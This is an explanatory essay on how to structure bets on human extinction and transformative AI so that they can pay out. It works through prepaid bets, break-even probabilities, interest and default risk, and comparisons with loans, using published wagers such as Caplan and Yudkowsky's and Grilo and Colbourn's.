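# How to design bets on human extinction and transformative AI that can pay out

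## Why an ordinary bet on extinction cannot pay

In a bet on human extinction, one person (the yes side) predicts that humanity will be extinct by a given date, and another (the no side) predicts that it will not. People bet in the same way on transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for better or worse. The stakes are usually modest, at $100 in the best-known bet and €10,000 in one of the larger ones.

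Interest in such bets comes largely from economists, many of whom trust a bet more than a stated opinion. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts how the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have repeatedly challenged people who expect an AI catastrophe to bet on it, and have treated a refusal as a reason to dismiss the view. A simpler explanation for many refusals is that an ordinary bet loses money for anyone who bets on extinction, even if they turn out to be right.

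Suppose two people bet $100 at even odds on whether humans will be extinct by 1 January 2035, with the loser paying on that date. The one betting on extinction thinks it has a 90% probability. If she could spend her winnings, the bet would be worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80 to her on average. But if she is right, she will be dead, and so will the person who owes her the money and everyone who could have sold her something for it. The winnings are therefore worth nothing to her, and the bet's expected value is 0.9 × $0 − 0.1 × $100 = −$10.

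Now suppose she bets against extinction, contrary to her own belief. If humanity survives, she wins $100. If it goes extinct, she owes $100, but nobody will be left to collect it. Her expected gain is 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 = +$10.

Longer odds do not help. If her opponent offered a million dollars against her $100, she would still expect to lose $10, because the million would also come due only after everyone was dead. In general, someone who bets yes with credence p and stake S expects to lose (1 − p) × S, however large the promised winnings. At a credence of 99%, the expected loss on $100 is still $1. So a person who thinks extinction nearly certain and a person who thinks it absurd both want to bet no, and neither can find anyone to bet yes. Extinction questions on prediction markets, where strangers trade contracts on future events, have the same problem. The economist Garett Jones observed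 on Econlib (2012) that prophets of doom expect to be right in a world "where nobody can reward them for being right".

### What $100 is worth afterwards

Extinction is the clearest example of an outcome that could keep a bet from being settled properly. Joshua Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* lists four such outcomes: human extinction, an extreme utopia, an extreme dystopia, and a future in which technology has so copied or merged the bettors' minds that it is unclear who owes what to whom. For most purposes, it is enough to consider the following four outcomes.

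| Outcome at the settlement date | Does the contract settle? | What $100 is worth to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No; both parties are dead | Nothing |
| AI-made abundance | Probably, if courts and payment systems survive | Perhaps very little, since the winner already has most of what money buys |
| Survival with broken markets | Seldom; the loser may be alive but out of reach | Little as currency; food, land or tools would hold value better |
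| Ordinary life | Yes | About $100, less inflation |

The table includes abundance because a payment is only worth what it adds to the winner's life. If AI makes goods extremely cheap, $100 will buy more than it does today, but a person who already lacks nothing will gain little from buying more. Elon Musk holds a strong version of this view. Fortune (2026) reported that in January he told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years off, because "It won't matter". He has since said that money itself will stop being relevant (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*). NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes a more guarded warning from OpenAI to investors, that it may be hard to know what role money will play after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human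 level). Musk admits to being more optimistic than most people, and OpenAI's warning describes a risk, not a forecast. Still, even a fair chance that money will lose its use is enough to distort the price a bettor will accept.

Suppose that someone 90% sure of transformative AI makes the plain $100 bet on it, and that if she wins, $100 will do her as much good as $5 does now. Her expected gain is 0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $100 = −$5.50. At even odds, she avoids an expected loss only if a dollar keeps at least a ninth of its present usefulness. Unlike the bettor on extinction, though, she can ask for longer odds, and winnings of more than about $222 against her $100 would give her a gain on average. This works only if a dollar keeps some use, and nobody knows how much it will keep. In a bet on extinction, abundance would instead leave the person who bet against extinction winning money he hardly needs.

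Fox and the economist Robin Hanson addressed part of this difficulty in a bet about whether the first AI to dominate humans would derive from emulations of human brains. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a broad stock index fund at the time of the bet is worth when the bet is settled. The stake grows with the stock market, so a boom does not shrink it relative to other people's wealth. But the winner may still no longer want anything that wealth can buy. They also agreed that the bet is void if its terms make little sense when the time comes to settle it.

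A more familiar problem is that markets could break down. If a war or an engineered pandemic destroyed the banks and the communications network but left many people alive, the no side would have won a bet on extinction but would have no practical way to find the loser and collect. *You can't really bet on doom* adds a problem of timing, which can arise even if markets keep working. Suppose a person bets that collapse will come between 2028 and 2030, but those years bring record growth and the collapse comes in 2032. She was right about nearly everything except the date, but she has to pay in 2030 and still dies in the collapse.

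Money can also lose its use well before the event. Many people who expect an AI catastrophe want money in order to prevent it, so they need it before the point of no return, after which nobody can change the outcome. *How can I bet on short timelines*, a LessWrong post, puts the chance of passing that point by 2030 at about 50% and the value of any later payment at "approximately zero". Winnings paid after that point might still buy a long holiday, but research or campaigning funded with them would come too late. The deadline for a useful payment therefore depends on what the winner plans to do with the money, and for some of the most likely bettors it falls years before the disaster.

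### The cost of waiting and the risk of default

Most fixes for the plain bet change when money is paid. In the most common one, the no side pays at the start, and the yes side returns a larger sum if the world survives. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, sums this up as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." When payments fall years apart, a bet resembles a loan, so describing it requires a few financial terms.

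The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. If a savings account pays 5% while prices rise by 3%, the real rate is about 2%, meaning the saver can buy about 2% more after a year.

Compounding means that interest earns interest. At a real rate of 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years. Caplan (2017) used this calculation to judge his bet with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Caplan paid $100 for a possible $200 in 2030.

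Present value reverses the same calculation to give the sum today that would grow into a given sum later. At an interest rate of 5.5%, $200 due in 13 years has a present value of about $100, so paying $100 today for that promise looks like a fair exchange. At 2%, its present value is about $155, so the same $100 price looks like a bargain.

Opportunity cost is what the money would have earned or bought if its owner had not put it into the bet. Vasco Grilo (2024) calculated his in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He paid €10,000 in 2024 in return for a promise of €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Global stocks had returned about 5% a year in real terms since 1900, and at that rate his money would have grown to about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet. Only what he receives above that amount counts as a gain.

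Counterparty risk is the risk that the other party cannot or will not pay. Grilo needed to receive 60% of the promised €20,000 to match his investments, and he assumed 90% when he estimated the benefits. The difference gave him room to have misjudged Colbourn.

Collateral is an asset that a borrower pledges in case of default, such as the house in a mortgage. Jones guessed in 2012 that someone who takes $1 now should promise to repay about $2 in twelve years with collateral, or maybe $4 without it. Those amounts imply annual interest rates of about 6% and 12%. On his rough figures, half of the unsecured repayment compensates the lender for the risk that the borrower will not repay, which is separate from the risk of extinction.

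### Four reasons to make such a bet

People who argue about whether these bets "work" often have different purposes in mind, and a design can serve one purpose but fail at another.

One purpose of betting is to make money. Grilo wanted to give his winnings to animal-welfare charities, and the bet succeeds for him if the repayment beats the stock market. The arithmetic above shows that a plain bet on extinction is useless to anyone who takes the yes side for this purpose.

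A second purpose is to reveal credences, so that an outsider can tell from the terms how likely each party thinks the event is. This is hard because the same financial behaviour fits many beliefs. In Fox's example, someone may save nothing for retirement because he expects extinction, because he expects a utopia in which savings are pointless, or because he is improvident, as most people who save nothing are. Someone who expects a drastic transformation may even save more than usual, hoping that old money will keep its value afterwards. Explicit bets can mislead in the same way. In the comments under Caplan's 2017 announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that his side of the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the date. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning record to help humanity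 survive.

Hedging is a third purpose. A hedge pays out when its holder is otherwise worse off, as fire insurance does, and a person can sensibly buy one against an event she thinks unlikely. Nobody can hedge against extinction, since no payment can make up for it, but people can hedge against lesser misfortunes. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the party who bets on a crash by 2029 treats his stake as a hedge and intends to spend any winnings on organising resistance to the weakened AI companies. His opponent, an experienced trader, is betting for profit. Reading the odds as a simple average of their two beliefs would ignore what each of them wants the money for.

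The last purpose is public signalling. Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI and took the yes side against Grilo, said his major motive was to put his money where his mouth was. Even the plain bet has some merit as a signal, because it costs a believer much less than it costs a pretender. Someone 90% sure of extinction expects to lose $10 by taking the yes side for $100, while someone who puts it at 1% expects to lose $99. But a pretender with an audience might gladly pay $99 for the publicity. Colbourn seems to have seen this problem. He offered to bet as much as $250,000, saying that a smaller sum would not have the same impact.

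### Four tests for a better design

Any replacement for the ordinary bet has to meet four conditions. How much each one matters depends on the bettor's purpose. For example, a bettor who wants attention can accept a price that would be too bad for one who wants income.

- The winner receives the money while it is still useful. The plain bet fails here for the yes side, and a contract that settles after the point of no return fails for anyone who wanted to change the outcome.
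- The loser can pay. A person who firmly expects the world to end in 2030 has little reason to keep savings beyond that year, so the very belief that makes her willing to bet also makes her a poor debtor.
- Neither side has to lock up more than it receives. If the yes side gets $100 today but must set aside $200 as security for the repayment, she has $100 less to use than if she had never bet. Readers of Grilo's post pressed this objection against Colbourn's side of the deal.
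- The price reflects belief in the event rather than something else. Ted Sanders, a reader of Caplan's 2017 post, counted three separate wagers inside the bet with Yudkowsky: that both parties or their estates would remember to settle, that real interest rates would stay low, and that the world would not end. He thought that the first mattered most to its expected value. Caplan himself described it as primarily a bet on interest rates.

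## Paying the yes side first, and setting the price

In a prepaid bet, the no side pays when the bet is made, and the yes side repays a larger sum if the event has not happened by the agreed date. If humanity has died out by then, the yes side will already have received its winnings.

Jones proposed a contract of this kind, which he called an "uninsurance policy", in his 2012 post for Econlib. A household with fire insurance pays premiums and collects if the house burns down, whereas someone who writes an uninsurance policy on the end of the world collects the premium first and pays out only if the world survives. Jones expected lawyers and insurance companies to help arrange such contracts, since Lloyd's of London already sells hole-in-one insurance, which pays out on a happy event. One reader asked for an example of an insurer that would pay before the event, noting that it is already hard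 to get insurers to pay afterwards.

The idea predated the post. Another reader pointed to Yudkowsky's essay *The Apocalypse Bet*, and a third replied that the two proposals were much the same and might just be economics folklore.

*[link] Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post that introduced Jones's proposal to the forum's readers, gives a simple version. Alice thinks the world will end within about a year, and Bob does not. Bob pays Alice today. If the world still exists after a year, she returns the money with interest, "plus a penalty for being wrong". Any borrower would owe the principal and interest, so only the penalty comes from the bet. The terms should depend on how confident Alice is, but Bob's confidence often has no effect on the price he should accept, although the post says that both matter.

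### The lowest credence at which the yes side gains

Suppose Alice receives a sum X now and must repay R after T years if humanity survives. Let p be her credence in extinction by then, and let r be the yearly real rate at which she would trade money now for money later if she were certain humanity would survive. If she has savings, r might be the return on them.

The repayment is worth R / (1 + r)^T in today's money, and Alice expects to make it with probability 1 − p. Her expected gain is therefore

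X − (1 − p) × R / (1 + r)^T.

Setting this to zero gives her break-even probability:

p* = 1 − X × (1 + r)^T / R.

She gains on average if her credence is above p* and loses if it is below.

For example, Alice might receive $100 and promise to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, in 13 years. With an ordinary loan at a real interest rate of 2%, she would repay about $129, so the other $71 is the penalty for being wrong. Since $129 is about 65% of $200, she breaks even if she thinks there is a 35% chance of extinction and a 65% chance that she will have to pay.

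A higher interest rate makes the bet more attractive to Alice. At 5%, the $100 grows to $189, the penalty shrinks to $11, and her break-even probability falls to about 6%. At 5.5%, her break-even probability reaches zero. She would then lose nothing by betting even if she were certain that humanity will survive, because she could invest the $100 and repay Bob from the proceeds.

Jones suggests that the pessimist repay $2 for each $1 after twelve years if there is collateral, and $4 if there isn't. By the same formula, with r at 5%, the $2 price suits anyone who puts the chance of disaster above about 10%, while the $4 price suits only someone who puts it above 55%.

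All of this assumes that the repayment costs Alice nothing if the world ends. That is true if she will repay out of later wages, or by selling a house she would have kept living in anyway. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that even if she has spent all her savings by then, she will still have her "human capital", the skills to earn the money back. But if Bob makes her set aside the full repayment on the first day, and that money earns less interest than the rate built into the bet, she loses money however sure of extinction she is.

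### Why the no side's credence usually drops out

Bob's position depends on what he would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose he would have invested it at rate r until the settlement date. Let d be the probability that Alice pays what she owes if humanity survives.

| Bob's choice | Value at the settlement date if humanity survives | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Make the bet | d × R on average | Nothing |
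| Invest the money | X × (1 + r)^T | Nothing |

The last column is the same in both rows, since an index fund is as useless to a dead man as a promise from Alice. If q is Bob's credence in extinction, each choice pays only with probability 1 − q, and this factor appears on both sides of the comparison:

(1 − q) × d × R > (1 − q) × X × (1 + r)^T.

It cancels unless Bob is certain of extinction, leaving

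d × R > X × (1 + r)^T.

Bob should accept if the repayment, after allowing for the risk of default, beats his other investments, however likely he thinks extinction is. When Grilo made his bet with Colbourn, he put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. If he had put it at one in ten, the bet would still have beaten his index fund by the same margin in every future in which he could collect.

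Caplan came close to saying this when he described his 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought higher rates were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than the end of the world. The contract named only AI outside human control, but he said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he could not collect after any apocalypse. Likewise, if an asteroid had killed everyone in 2025, Yudkowsky would technically have lost the bet, but nobody would have been left to collect his $200. The named cause therefore has almost no effect on the price of a prepaid bet on extinction.

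Alice and Bob can both gain from the bet without disagreeing about the risk. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance of extinction within 13 years, both use a real rate of 2%, and Bob trusts Alice completely. Bob gains from any repayment above $129 on his $100. Alice gains from any repayment below about $162, which is $129 divided by 0.8. At $145, both expect to be better off. The gain comes from the worlds where extinction happens, because there Alice has spent money that Bob would have left in an account. Such a bet therefore doesn't show that the two people hold different views of the future, since they may differ only in what they would do with $100.

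Bob's credence does matter if he would otherwise have spent the money. A holiday this summer is worth having even if the world ends in the autumn, so he loses something by giving it up whether or not the world survives. He then needs (1 − q) × d × R to exceed X × (1 + r)^T, where r is now the rate at which he would trade present spending for later spending. On Grilo's terms, with r at 5% and repayment certain, this condition fails once q passes 40%. People who think extinction that likely will seldom take the no side, but someone at 10% or 20% might, and he should ask for a slightly larger repayment if the money would have gone on a holiday than if it would have stayed in a fund.

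It also matters whether the repayment depends on something that could go either way while people are still alive. One reader of Caplan's announcement said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives it. He collects nothing if no such AI is created. Ignoring interest, the price makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of both things happening above 1%. He regarded the world's survival as certain and the arrival of superintelligence as the main doubt. His $10 is therefore some evidence of what he believed, while Caplan's $100 is not.

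### The bets people have made

Three prepaid bets on extinction have published terms. In the first, made in January 2017, Yudkowsky must repay Caplan if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. In the second, Grilo sent his money straight to PauseAI. In the third, which Caplan announced in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026, he paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500 if the world has not ended by the same 2030 deadline. All three repayments rise with the US consumer price index or a similar measure of inflation, so the returns below are adjusted for inflation.

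| Bet | Paid first | Repayment | Years | Implied return per year | Break-even if r = 2% | Break-even if r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 40% |

The implied return is the annual rate at which the first payment, X, would grow into the repayment, R, over T years, or (R / X)^(1/T) − 1. All three bets double the no side's money, but doubling it in under four years requires nearly four times the annual return needed to double it in thirteen.

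Caplan wrote that Colbourn had accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky, and acknowledged that the shorter wait made them much better for himself. He added that people who fear AI ought to think the terms had become worse for him, since AI had advanced faster after 2017 than most people expected and it was now easier to foresee him losing. Both claims can be true, but the second bet is as good for the yes side as the first only if the risk has risen a great deal.

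The two bets can be compared by converting each break-even probability into a constant yearly risk. The yes side breaks even when the chance of surviving each year equals (1 + r) / (1 + implied return). With r at 5%, Yudkowsky broke even at a risk of about 0.5% a year, while Colbourn needs about 13%. With r at 2%, the figures are roughly 3% and 15%. So for Colbourn to have as good a bargain as Yudkowsky, the yearly risk must have grown about fivefold if r is 2% and nearly thirtyfold if r is 5%.

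Mark Bahner, a reader of the 2017 post, thought Yudkowsky should have waited until much closer to the supposed apocalypse. Waiting brings better information, but if the yes side must still repay double by the same deadline, each year of delay removes a year of risk from the bet and a year of using the cash. Colbourn would have needed a discount to make waiting worthwhile on price alone.

The no side's margin for default also varies widely. Grilo's bet returns about 17% a year even with the 10% shortfall he allowed for, and Caplan has a similar margin in his 2026 bet. In his 2017 bet, Caplan had very little margin if his alternative was stocks returning 5% a year. He would then have needed to be about 94% sure that Yudkowsky or his heirs would pay, and a 10% chance of default would have cut his expected return to 4.6%. If his alternative was safer savings at 2%, a 65% chance of payment would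 have been enough. Sanders's suspicion that settlement mattered more than the end of the world was therefore reasonable for that bet, but much less so for the later ones.

Outside those three bets, there is little evidence about what the no side will accept. Before Grilo approached him, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering on X to take money and pay back double after five years, a return of about 15% a year. He had found one taker, for roughly $30. Many people may not have seen the offer, and several more came forward after Grilo published his bet. Still, 15% is a very high return for anyone who thinks extinction absurd and trusts the borrower. The poor response is consistent with strangers doubting that they would be repaid, and is not evidence that they feared extinction.

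### What the terms show about the yes side

If Colbourn cared only about his expected gain and discounted money by 5% a year from 2024 to 2028, accepting Grilo's bet would show that he put the chance of extinction by the deadline above 40%. His own statements are close to that. He told Grilo that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that doom was about 90% likely once it arrived. Elsewhere in the discussion, he gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay.

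Grilo's estimate of Colbourn's position shows how much the interest rate matters. Receiving €10,000 now and facing a 50% chance of losing €20,000 later add up to zero. Since Grilo understood Colbourn's median date for extinction to fall slightly after January 2028, he concluded that Colbourn expected to lose a little. But Grilo treated a euro in 2028 as equal to a euro in 2024. If Colbourn's credence in extinction by January 2028 was 48%, he would expect to lose €400 without interest. With r at 5%, the €20,000 repayment is worth only about €16,700 in 2024 money, so he would expect to gain about €1,300.

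Colbourn's actual rate was probably much higher than 5%, because he held start-up shares and cryptocurrency and expected his investments to more than double over the period if humanity survived. Anyone who can double her money in 3.67 years has a break-even probability of zero, so she should take Grilo's terms even if she thinks extinction is impossible. One critic in the discussion made the general point that such a person is betting on high returns to capital rather than on extinction.

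Colbourn also judged that $10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. This alone would nearly justify promising to repay double. But the judgement reflects both his fear of extinction, since a donation at the end of 2027 does no good if everyone is dead, and his belief that early campaigning works better than late campaigning. An outsider cannot tell from the terms of the bet how much each contributed.

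An observer can infer from a prepaid bet that the yes side's credence is above a certain level only if he knows her interest rate and has ruled out her other motives. A commenter on the 2017 post, "blink", thought this was hopeless in Yudkowsky's case because Yudkowsky so clearly wanted to lose. Another, Silas Barta, complained that the sums were trivial compared with what the two men would earn over the life of the bet. Publicity or amusement could easily be worth more to a bettor than a $100 stake. That is less likely with Grilo's €10,000, but publicity was Colbourn's main purpose in that bet.

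We can learn even less from the terms about what the no side thinks about extinction, because the repayment depends on how many people are competing on each side. If many trustworthy pessimists wanted Bob's money, he could hold out for a high repayment. If many optimists wanted to fund one pessimist, they would bid the repayment down towards ordinary interest plus an allowance for default, as lenders do.

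### Quoting the interest and the odds separately

Much of the confusion comes from stating the repayment as a single number. "Double your money" sounds like even odds, but in the 2017 bet nearly all of the extra $100 could be interest. It is clearer to agree on an interest rate first and then add the penalty as a percentage of what the loan would otherwise have grown to:

R = X × (1 + r)^T × (1 + m).

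Here m is the premium, the part of the price that pays for the disagreement. If the agreed rate is also the yes side's own rate, her break-even probability depends on m alone, because the rest of the formula cancels:

p* = m / (1 + m).

A premium of 20% of the ordinary repayment breaks even at a probability of one in six, a premium of 50% at one in three, and a premium of 100% at one in two. At an interest rate of 5%, the premium was about 6% in the 2017 bet and about 67% in Grilo's.

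An offer on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 followed this method. Grilo had said under an essay there that he was open to bets of up to $10,000 against the early arrival of powerful AI. A commenter named Ryan, apparently the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom the essay thanks in a footnote, proposed something larger. Grilo would pay him $50,000 at once, and he would send back $75,000 if AI could not do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. He showed how he had reached the price:

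$50,000 × (1 + 1/5) × 1.045^5.5.

The last factor is 5.5 years of interest at 4.5%, which turns $50,000 into about $63,700. The premium of one fifth raises this to about $76,400, which Ryan rounded down to $75,000. The stated premium breaks even at a probability of 16.7%, and the rounding lowers this to about 15%. Anyone can find this small discrepancy because Ryan gave the parts as well as the total.

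Since people would still be alive and using money after this event, Grilo's credence does not cancel out. If he invests the $50,000, he keeps the proceeds even if AI learns to do the engineer's job, but if he bets, he gets nothing in that case. He therefore gains from betting only if his credence is below one in six, the same threshold that Ryan's must exceed. A trade at this price would have implied that Grilo's credence was below one in six and Ryan's was above it, provided that they accepted the same interest rate and Grilo expected to be paid.

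They did not accept the same interest rate. Grilo expected stocks to grow by perhaps 10% a year over the next five years. At that rate his $50,000 would have reached about $84,500 by 2031, so Ryan's $75,000 would have left him worse off even if he had been certain of winning. Keeping the one-fifth premium at 10% interest would have required a repayment of about $101,000. Quoting the interest rate separately from the premium made it easy to see that this part of the disagreement was about the stock market. Grilo also declined because the sum was a large fraction of his savings and because he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, though he doubted that this would set off an explosion in economic growth.

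Two people who cannot agree on a future interest rate can name a stock index fund instead, as Fox and Hanson did for their bet, and have the yes side repay what the original sum would have become in that fund, plus the premium. With a 20% premium, she repays $72,000 on $50,000 if the fund grows by 20%, and $180,000 if it triples. This removes the wager on interest rates that Caplan saw in his own bet. But the yes side then owes the most after a stock market boom, so she should agree only if she expects to own enough shares, or to earn enough, to repay the debt.

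## Whether a prepaid bet is better than an ordinary loan

When Caplan announced his 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments, "How is this different from any other loan?" He also wondered whether he would still have to pay his mortgage if the world ended. Nobody would be left to collect it, so anyone with a mortgage has already made a small bet that the world will end.

iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* works through the equivalence in round numbers. If Bob pays Alice $100 today and she owes him $200 in ten years, her cash flows are those of a borrower who takes $100 at 7.18% a year and pays all the interest at the end, because $100 × 1.0718^10 = $200. The bet has a clause about extinction and the loan does not, but nobody could enforce the loan after extinction either.

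Suppose Alice could also borrow from a bank at a yearly rate b, again with everything due at the end. She would owe R under the bet and X × (1 + b)^T under the loan, and in both cases she expects to pay with probability 1 − p. The bet is cheaper for her if

(1 − p) × R < (1 − p) × X × (1 + b)^T.

Her credence doesn't affect whether the bet is better than a loan, just as Bob's didn't affect his comparison of the bet with an index fund. At 5% interest, she would owe the bank $163 after ten years, instead of the $200 she would owe Bob. Her credence still affects whether she should take anyone's money. But once she has decided that she wants $100 now, she should get it from the cheapest source, so anyone on the yes side who can borrow more cheaply should refuse the bet.

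Ignoring inflation can make the bet look cheaper than a loan. Yudkowsky promised Caplan $200, adjusted for consumer prices, which at 2% inflation becomes $259 after 13 years. A $100 bank loan at 6% would have cost him $213 over the same period, so the loan would have been cheaper.

A prepaid bet can still benefit both parties if Alice's bank would charge her more than Bob's savings earn. If he earns 2% and she would pay 12%, a rate between the two could suit them both, after allowing for default. They would share the margin that a bank normally keeps. Robin Hanson remarked in 2007 that such bets recover interest rates.

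### The loans on offer

Alice would ideally borrow for many years at a fixed rate, repay nothing until the end, and pledge no collateral that a lender could seize early. A prepaid bet can offer all these terms, but rarely for a large sum.

| Source of money | Security | Payments before the final date | Main limit or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid bet | Often none | None | Few takers, and often a high price |
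| Balloon mortgage | Land or a house | None, or interest only | A large debt falls due at once |
| Home-equity credit | The owner's share of a house's value | Interest, often at a variable rate | The lender wants proof of income and may take the house |
| Fixed-rate mortgage | A house | Monthly interest and principal | The money is mostly tied up in the house |
| Personal loan | The borrower's income | Monthly instalments | Much of the debt is repaid early |
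| Loan against shares | The shares | Interest | The broker may demand more money or sell the shares |
| Crypto-backed loan | Cryptocurrency worth more than the loan | Usually none required, but interest builds up | The collateral may be sold or lost |

Alice can also spend what she already has. A reader of Jones's proposal on Econlib pointed out that a policy limited to her net worth would add little, because she could sell her assets and aim to have nothing left at the end. He thought she would need only "debt with a sufficiently long term" to do the same with borrowed money.

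The timing of repayments can matter as much as the interest rate. On a four-year personal loan of €10,000 at 11%, the borrower pays about €258 a month. After two years, she has paid about €6,200 and still owes about €5,500. If humanity dies out then, she would have paid nothing had she taken a balloon loan with the whole repayment due at the end.

Balloon loans are risky for lenders for the same reason. If the borrower defaults halfway through an ordinary loan, the lender has at least recovered some of the money. Most balloon loans are therefore mortgages on land. Fewer banks have offered balloon loans since they contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, but some smaller institutions still do, according to iter.ca.

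A fixed-rate mortgage is easier to find than a prepaid bet and can be very cheap. In *On AI and Interest Rates*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls taking out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5% in 2021. At that rate, $100 grows to only $128 in ten years, before subtracting inflation. He says the mortgage has since made him more money than all his other income combined. AI made him more eager to borrow, and to borrow more, but he thought the mortgage was a bargain regardless of AI, so an observer could not have inferred much about his view of AI from it.

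People with investments can borrow against them, and a commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* suggested a way to do this. Someone with $20,000 in shares sells them, spends $10,000, and uses the other $10,000 plus a $10,000 loan from a broker to buy the same shares again. She then owns $20,000 of shares, as before, and owes the broker $10,000.

If the shares then lose half their value, they are worth only what she owes, but the broker will usually act sooner. If he requires her own stake to be at least a quarter of the shares' value, a fall of one third triggers a margin call, which is a demand for more money. If she cannot pay, he sells the shares. This is a serious danger for someone who expects an AI catastrophe, because a market panic could easily come years before it.

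Crypto-backed loans carry a similar risk. On Aave, a lending service run by software, a borrower deposits cryptocurrency worth more than the loan as collateral and does not need to prove income. If the cryptocurrency's price falls too far, the collateral can be sold to repay the lenders. The interest rate can also change, so the borrower does not know at the start what the loan will cost.

### Could Colbourn have borrowed the money?

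In the same discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the bet was bad for Colbourn even if Colbourn's own beliefs were right. He could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about €15,000 in four years, which implies an annual interest rate of about 11%. Under the bet, he will owe about €21,900 in January 2028 if prices rise by 2.5% a year, nearly €7,000 more than with the loan.

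Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He had failed to get a mortgage on a rental house in Manchester because lenders considered his small, irregular rent rather than his assets. Another commenter had suggested home-equity credit, especially for a bet near the $250,000 Colbourn was willing to make, where the fixed fees would matter less, but Colbourn faced the same obstacle. He had a loan on Aave at about 10%, but he worried that the rate might exceed 15% over five years and that he might lose his collateral.

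His answer rules out the bank loan, but not the crypto loan. After 3.67 years, he would have owed about €14,200 at 10% interest, or about €16,700 at a constant 15%. The 15% threshold makes sense for his earlier offer on X, which doubled the other person's money in five years. Grilo's terms were much more expensive, and the Aave rate would have had to average about 24% to match them.

In return for the higher price, Colbourn did not have to pledge collateral. A cryptocurrency crash cannot force him to repay Grilo early, though it could leave him unable to repay on time. A commenter named Sasha pointed out that someone who bets because borrowing is too risky is asking the other party to take on the risk. Grilo could reasonably charge for taking on that risk.

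Grilo thought that a person should borrow from banks until another loan would cost as much as the available bets, and then use both. In his view, someone who turns down a worthwhile bet because loans are cheaper should be taking out more loans. This is right as long as lenders eventually raise their rates or stop lending, as they normally do. Colbourn, for example, could not get a bank loan at all.

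A loan also could not have given Colbourn publicity, his main purpose in betting. Borrowing €10,000 from Aave would not have started a long public argument about extinction.

### Kokotajlo's objection, and stakes other than money

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020) that he would do better with a low-interest loan than with a bet, however good the odds and even if the other party paid first. One reader suggested that he accept $100 immediately and return $1,000 in 2035. That is an interest rate of nearly 17% a year. With a loan at 5%, he would have repaid $208.

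Taken literally, Kokotajlo's claim is too strong. If someone had offered him $100 up front in exchange for repaying $101 in 2035, he should have accepted. But a person who can earn 5% elsewhere has no financial reason to make that offer. Kokotajlo's argument therefore works for anyone who can borrow at close to the rate other people earn on their investments.

He had little use for a modest loan either, because he already had enough money for his research and only a much larger sum would have let him do significantly more good. He needed knowledge about what to do and capable people to help him do it. He therefore proposed a different exchange. Colleagues who expected AI later would act for five years as if he were right, and after that he would act as if they were right.

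In a follow-up post, he developed three offers to people with longer timelines:

- He would pay them now if they promised to admit publicly that he had been right, and to give him a platform, should they later come round to his view. They would be the judges, though, which would give them a reason to decide that he was wrong.
- He would pay them for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with a coupon for a second one. Nobody would need to settle anything later, but he doubted that forced conversations would change many minds.
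- They would spend a percentage of their working hours on his projects for five years, and he would spend the same percentage of his on theirs for the rest of his life. He thought this was probably too much to ask.

The exchange of working hours has the same structure as a prepaid bet, since Kokotajlo receives the labour first and repays it later if humanity survives. His own objection does not apply here, because banks do not lend a trusted colleague's time. But there is no market rate to compare the terms with, and one person's hours may be worth far more than another's, so an outsider would struggle to infer a credence from the terms.

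### Would people who expect doom borrow heavily?

After his 2026 bet with Colbourn, Caplan wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He argued that doomers "obviously would" if they took their view seriously.

It is fair to ask some people who expect human extinction soon why they don't take out long-term loans. *You can't really bet on doom* repeats an anecdote from Paul Bloom about a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom asked whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, he avoided the question. For someone that confident, a ten-year loan with all repayment due at the end is worth taking at any annual interest rate below about 58%, even if the borrower's own savings earn nothing.

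Most people who worry about AI are much less certain about the date. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz describes Yudkowsky as believing, roughly, that very powerful AI could come soon, seems inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapses, and would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose we read this as a 90% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 27 years. The chance of extinction in the first ten years is then only about a third, so the borrower will probably have to repay a ten-year loan. She expects to gain only if the interest rate is less than about 4 percentage points above what her own money earns. A cheap mortgage may have a low enough rate, but an expensive personal loan will not. Mowshowitz advises against heavy debt, except for a mortgage.

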